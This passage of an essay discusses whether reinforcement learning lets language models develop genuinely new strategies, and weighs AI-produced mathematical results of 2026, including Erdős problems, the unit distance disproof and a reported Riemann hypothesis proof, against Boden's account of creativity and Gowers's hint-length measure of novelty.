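Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small network on chains of single replacements in strings of letters, such as *ae* to *c* or *bc* to *a*. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. The network began to take shortcuts, such as replacing *bae* directly with *a*, which combines the two replacements above. No step in the pretraining data combined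 replacements in this way. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the network trained with rewards could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The token limit may exaggerate this contrast, since the pretrained network might have solved some of the problems the long way with more tokens. The shortcuts were still new, but they emerged well only when the pretraining data contained several shortening steps in a row. A network that saw such steps about as often, but more scattered, developed far fewer shortcuts.

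Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logical expressions, using invented symbols for the operations. After training, the model simplified "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" to X in seven of nine cases. (The second part is always false, so it can be dropped.) No example demonstrated this shortcut, and no training problem required it. Qwen's pretraining data probably included the underlying logic, but the model had to apply it to unfamiliar symbols.

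A similar study, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), found no new strategies. The researchers gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols for the numbers. Some were easier to solve by working forwards and others by working backwards from the result. Models that had seen examples of both methods learned through reinforcement learning which to use, and got at least 95 percent right. Models that had seen only the forward method levelled off at about 60 percent, and those that had seen only the backward method at about 50 percent. None of them invented the method they had not seen. Combining familiar steps may therefore be much easier for this kind of training than finding a different approach, though neither study tested a large model.

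Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. In Qu's experiment, three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Doing both in that order turns 41873 into 18734 and then 48734. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem.

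Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised the single-attempt success rate of Google's Gemma from zero to about 48 percent. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. These few lucky successes had apparently given the training something to reinforce. After one of the Qwen models was given 100 worked examples of combined operations, its success rate was 6 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45 percent.

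A teacher can also supply the first successes. Cai and colleagues gave each of five models 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with reinforcement learning, and did this three times. The base models had failed all 256 attempts at each of a total of 538 test problems, and 226 of these became solvable. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one could solve problems that its base model could not. In these cases, it makes sense to look for the source of the new ability in the teacher's examples.

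All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has not released the base model of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot measure how often it would have solved the First Proof problems. But even if the base model could solve them once in a thousand attempts, this would not support the strong claim, because those solutions were probably not in its training data either.

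## Creativity and the mathematical discoveries of 2026

People who say that models cannot create usually mean more by creativity than novelty. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose 1990 book *The Creative Mind* influenced much of the later discussion of computers and creativity, held that a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished several ways an idea can be new, and versions of the strong claim differ on which of these they rule out for models.

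Boden called having an idea that is new to the person psychological creativity, and having one that nobody has had before historical creativity. A child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even number is creative only in the psychological sense. For a model, the nearest equivalent of "new to the person" is an output that goes beyond the training data and the prompt.

Boden also described three ways people arrive at new ideas. They can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a metaphor. They can explore what a set of rules allows, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Or they can change the rules, as mathematicians did in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

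If models only copy, they can do none of this. If they only recombine, they can produce new combinations but can't change the rules. Whether they can also explore depends on the size of the pieces, since even the most original fugue consists of familiar notes. If the claim about knowledge and ability is true, a model could produce new metaphors but could not discover a truth by any of Boden's three routes. The weak claim rules out none of this, because composers who changed the rules of music depended on the music they had heard just as much as their imitators did.

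### Originality in writing

It is hard to show that a piece of writing is creative, because nobody can search everything people have ever written, and new wording is often bad. Professional writers who rated fiction for Saakyan and colleagues, for example, called most of the unusual wording uncreative.

To study how similar language models' outputs are, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Marcus Aurelius compared time to a river in the second century.

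A reader who saw only one of the weaver answers might have thought it fairly original. The study supports the claim that models only recombine when nobody asks for anything unusual. But it doesn't establish a limit on what they can write, because typical answers can't show what a model can do at its best.

### Two Erdős problems

Mathematics offers a stricter test because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and a literature search can usually establish whether somebody else found it first. Many of the early cases involved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems on a website.

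On Christmas morning in 2025, mathematics student Kevin Barreto posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

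That solution was not historically new, and it may not have been new to the model either, since the 1977 paper or a later account of it could have been in the training data. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that people could at first laugh off the models' successes because many of their "solutions" were already in the literature.

Problem 1196 is about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides any other, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(*a* ln *a*) for each number *a* in it. The example scores about 0.91, and the set of all prime numbers has the maximum score, about 1.64. Erdős guessed that if a set contains only very large numbers, its score can't be much above 1. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved that the primes have the highest score, tried to prove this guess too but got stuck.

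In April 2026 Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and received a proof. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Lichtman said the raw proof was quite poor and took an expert to understand. He and Tao shortened it, and they think the method may have other uses.

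In Boden's terms, the proof of problem 1196 is a new combination, and as far as experts can tell, no one had made it before. The formula was almost certainly in the training data, so the proof is consistent with the claim that models only recombine. But it contradicts the claim that they can't solve a problem whose solution is missing from the data.

### The unit distance conjecture

The first result to impress mathematicians in general came a month later. It concerned Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which have 8 such pairs when arranged in a row and 12 when arranged in a three-by-three grid. A large grid with a spacing of 1 has about 2*n* such pairs, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair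 contains two points.

Erdős did better by making the grid finer. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges has 12 partners instead of 4, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

More generally, Erdős looked for a whole number *m* that is the sum of two squares in many ways, and chose the spacing so that a distance of √*m* steps equals 1. With *m* = 65, which is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point has 16 partners. With *m* = 1105, each point has 32.

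To see where these numbers come from, one can write each grid point as a Gaussian integer, *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored further in this system. For example, 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 is (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero:

```
(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
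(2 − i)(3 + 2i) = 8 + i
```

Each additional prime of this kind offers a choice between two factors, so it doubles the number of partners. But it also makes *m* larger, and the grid then needs more points to contain distances of √*m* steps. Erdős showed that the number of pairs grows as follows, where C is a constant:

```
n^(1 + C/log log n)
```

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, however small, the maximum number of pairs is less than *n* to the power 1 + δ once *n* is large enough. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, and for 80 years nobody found either.

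OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. It described the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are larger and larger arrangements of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. By a rough calculation, arrangements with an exponent of 1.014 have more pairs than the grid only when the number of points has around 10²¹ digits, but the conjecture was about what happens as the number of points grows without limit.

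### Number fields of growing degree

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding the solutions of certain equations to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one number in it. The field of the Gaussian integers has degree two, and adding √5 raises the degree to four.

A prime can have more factors in a field of higher degree. The prime 101 has two factors among the Gaussian integers, 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*. It has 1,000 factors in a suitable field of degree 1,000, and these come in 500 pairs. If one factor is chosen from each pair, this one prime provides 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

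Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof that needs only one prime, an idea Sawin had after reading the original. They let each factor occur up to *k* times, so each pair offers *k* + 1 choices. For a field in which the prime has *f* pairs of factors, the number of different steps of length 1 is then at least:

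```
(k + 1)^f / h
```

The class number *h* appears because some combinations of factors don't correspond to a number in the field. The proof sorts the combinations into *h* classes, and the largest class must contain at least 1/*h* of them. Comparing one combination in that class with each of the others produces the steps of length 1.

The argument would fail if *h* grew too fast, or if the numbers in the field became too thinly spread. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which both effects grow no faster than a fixed number to the power *f*. The Russian mathematicians Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such sequences exist. The shorter proof sets *k* to about 760 quadrillion, which is large enough that (*k* + 1)^*f* easily outgrows *h*. This crude choice gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any δ above zero disproves the conjecture.

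The numbers in the field form a regular lattice in a space of 2*f* dimensions, and the proof projects a bounded region of that lattice onto a plane. It uses a special type of field in which any number with length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in each of the other projections. A step of length 1 is therefore short in every projection, so unless it starts near the edge of the region, it ends at another point inside.

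The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with *f*. If there were 100^*f* points and 200^*f* pairs, for example, the number of pairs would be the number of points raised to the power log 200 / log 100, or about 1.15, whatever the value of *f*. Under the conjecture, no fixed exponent above 1 can hold for arbitrarily large sets of points.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument to study class numbers. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built sequences of fields in which infinitely many primes factor completely, which is more than the proof needs. Other mathematicians had used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient in this problem.

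### How novel was it?

Nine mathematicians wrote the paper with the shorter proof. Each added comments, and they disagree about how much the model contributed. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thinks the work shows that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". In the edited version of the model's reasoning that he read, the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly trying to disprove the conjecture, and worked methodically once it reached the important idea.

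Bloom's surprise faded slightly when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He explains that people had missed it because one mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about sequences of such fields to see that existing theory was sufficient.

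Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample with number fields. He considered letting their degree grow, but found the idea frightening because it often leads nowhere and leaves so many choices open. He grants that nothing in the finished proof is very surprising, but warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious after reading it.

Sawin's comments support Tsimerman. Sawin calculated that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other suitable field, and keeping that field fixed as the number of points grows, gives exactly Erdős's old bound. Someone who tested the idea in the most natural way would therefore have seen no sign that the choice of field mattered.

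Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. She may well be right, but the experts' ability to find a counterexample gives no reason to think that the model's was in its training data. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which built the model, conceded to Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

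By Boden's classification, the model explored a known kind of construction further than anyone else had and combined two distant fields of mathematics, but it did not change any rules. Its idea was valuable by a practical standard, because people soon used it. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version, for real numbers, of Erdős's conjecture that no large set can have both few different sums and few different products of two members. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is an example of one with few sums, and {1, 2, 4, 8} of one with few products.

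### A second model finds the same route

In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) later gave the unit distance problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Their program runs many copies of a model. Some propose strategies and others look for flaws in them, and the program carries partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central plan as OpenAI's proof.

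The solution was public by the time of this run, so the date when Google trained the model matters. *AI for mathematics* (2026), written in late March, mentions Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models that had recently solved an open problem about hypergraphs, so the model was in use nearly two months before OpenAI's announcement. Unless Google had since updated it under the same name, its training data can't have included the disproof.

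The rerun is still weaker evidence than the original result. Lin and colleagues say that the draft pursues a bound of the right form, but they don't say that it is a complete and checked proof. They also knew before they started that the conjecture was false, and a prompt that revealed this would give away a useful part of the solution.

### Gowers's measure

In his comments in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers, who runs a research group on automatic theorem proving, proposes a measure of how much a proof requires beyond what experts already know. The measure is the number of bits of hints that experts would need to reconstruct the proof. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given output.

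An expert could avoid needing a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* possible hints, so Gowers changes the measure to something like:

```
2^k + t
```

Here *t* is the time an expert needs to finish the proof with the hints. Suppose an expert needs 1,000 more steps with 20 bits of hints, and 50,000 more with 8 bits. The totals are about 1,050,000 and 50,256, so the proof is easier to reach from the shorter hint. A proof that is mostly a long calculation could have a short hint and a large *t*.

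Gowers imagines a book that translates strings of bits into hints, with the most commonly useful hints getting the shortest strings. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This takes only one bit, because the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers thinks it should count for more, since hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. If an expert gave the conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false, for example, learning that it was false would be worth −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits.

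The second hint amounts to generalising Erdős's construction. Gowers thinks this would take an expert a long way, because it is natural to see the grid as Gaussian integers and then try other number systems. Sawin suggested a third hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the primes bounded. He thought it would help a great deal but probably wouldn't make the rest routine.

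Gowers has the impression that the hints needed for the whole proof would be fairly short, even allowing for surprise. Many of the other ideas had already been published, so an expert would either know them or need only a hint to look them up.

Gowers compares this with a proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who largely solved a related Erdős problem about how few different distances *n* points can have. Their proof brought unexpected tools into the subject, which other mathematicians then used to solve many more problems. He guesses that an expert would have needed much longer hints to find the proof, because it contains several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

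When Bubeck told him about OpenAI's result, he misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning, he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a program finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Even so, he says he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

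By this measure, novelty is a matter of degree. Problem 333 needed little more than a hint to search Erdős's own papers. For problem 1196, the name of a formula might have been enough. The unit distance disproof needed somewhat more, and the Guth–Katz proof probably needed more still. If a model found a proof that needs long hints, it would be hard to argue that the literature already contained it in any useful sense.

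But nobody has counted the bits for any of these proofs, and Gowers describes himself as "speculating wildly". The count also depends on which experts are meant, since most people who worked on the unit distance problem were geometers and would have needed more help with number fields than Sawin would. People who have read a solution are poor judges of how small a hint would have led them to it. Nor does a short hint mean that the solution was in the data, since Sawin's calculation shows how a few missing words can keep experts from finding a proof for decades.

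### Results after May

Gowers suggested in May that AI might have an advantage mainly on problems that reward wide knowledge and patience and have solutions with short hints. He also bet that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a sofic group is roughly one that permutations of finite sets can approximate. Another result concerned networks in which a line in one of *k* colours joins each pair of points. With enough points, three of them must form a single-coloured triangle. Six points are enough for two colours, and the model proved that the number needed grows faster than any fixed number to the power *k*.

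Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he hadn't necessarily expected to see the second of these problems solved in his lifetime. Still, he found that most of the famous results from models were examples or counterexamples. He suspected that models do best where the method is to try many ideas, most of them not especially new, until one works, and that people are better at digging deeper into a problem until they find the solution. Experts' reactions gave this some support, because they were often amazed at first but decided after a closer look that a person would have needed only a small hint.

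Gowers also explains why it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above a certain size is the sum of three primes. Formally, one could describe this as finding an example of a number beyond which the rule always holds, but nobody does, because all the difficulty lies in proving the rule.

In October OpenAI released a much larger sample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. It counted 63 percent of these as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives the number of results as 706. Only 78 of the 372, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. About 42 percent of the 372 came with a complete proof that a computer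 could check. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. That is too little to run thousands of agents at once, but enough for a model to try many ideas. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave the model mathematical hints for the rest.

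The clearest test of Gowers's expectations came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. His conjecture was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Almost everyone believed it was true, and the proof confirmed this, so the result could not have come from finding a lucky counterexample.

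Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If so, the proof should contain one or the other, but it is 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Several independent programs have confirmed every step. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

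Nobody yet knows how long a hint an expert would need to find this proof. The 17 million lines are an upper limit, since a reader who had them would need nothing else, but the essential idea might fit in a paragraph. It is also unclear how much of that idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. Who proved the result first may also be in doubt, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a different proof with other mathematicians months earlier. He wrote it without AI, and they are still checking it.

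*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) says that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. It finds no precedent for this in the history of science and suggests that the closest comparison may be what professional Go players went through after the program AlphaGo appeared.

Gowers's bet that progress would continue has therefore held up very well. The idea that models are good mainly at counterexamples has held up less well, since counterexamples made up only about a fifth of OpenAI's October results and the Riemann proof is not one. His suggestion about short hints is harder to judge. The share of counterexamples doesn't test it, because a proof can follow from one small hint and a counterexample can need many. Testing it would require experts who don't know the new proofs to try to reconstruct them from hints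 of different lengths.

### Theories, questions and understanding

People chose nearly all the problems in these tests. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and Riemann posed his hypothesis. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who also commented on the unit distance disproof, points out that the best autonomous results came from giving models whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solved. Many mathematicians in his area, arithmetic geometry, spend their careers building a theory and rarely attack a single famous question. In May he thought AI had had minimal impact on the field, though he didn't expect that to last.

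None of these results is famous for a definition or a question that other mathematicians then adopted, so someone who thinks that models can't be creative in Boden's third sense, by changing the rules, can still point to that gap in the evidence. In October the blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated that AI raised productivity by only about 50 percent, even though it could often do hours of work in minutes. Doing mathematics also includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results, and AI was still bad at some parts of the job.

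In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) objects that the purpose of academic mathematics is mainly understanding rather than answers. He argues that without understanding, people can't even work out which answers they need. By this standard, the Riemann proof has so far achieved rather little. But this objection concerns what the proof does for its readers. It would apply equally if a person had written 17 million unreadable lines, and nobody would conclude that the person had copied them.

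Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, shares some of Cohn's concern. He says the 372 papers contain "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with those ideas once they understand them.

The mathematician Nestor Guillen accepts both that models have new ideas and that those ideas depend on other people's work. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should take communal pride when a model produces an insightful and novel idea. He felt this view was confirmed when Tristan Buckmaster gave two mathematicians in Madrid much of the credit for the method behind his blowup result in fluid dynamics. Guillen holds a version of the weak claim, which he uses to share credit for a discovery without denying that it took place.

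In a footnote to his comments in May, Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. It will be harder to tell when this happens than it was for proofs, because a computer can check a proof in hours, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether a definition is worth having.
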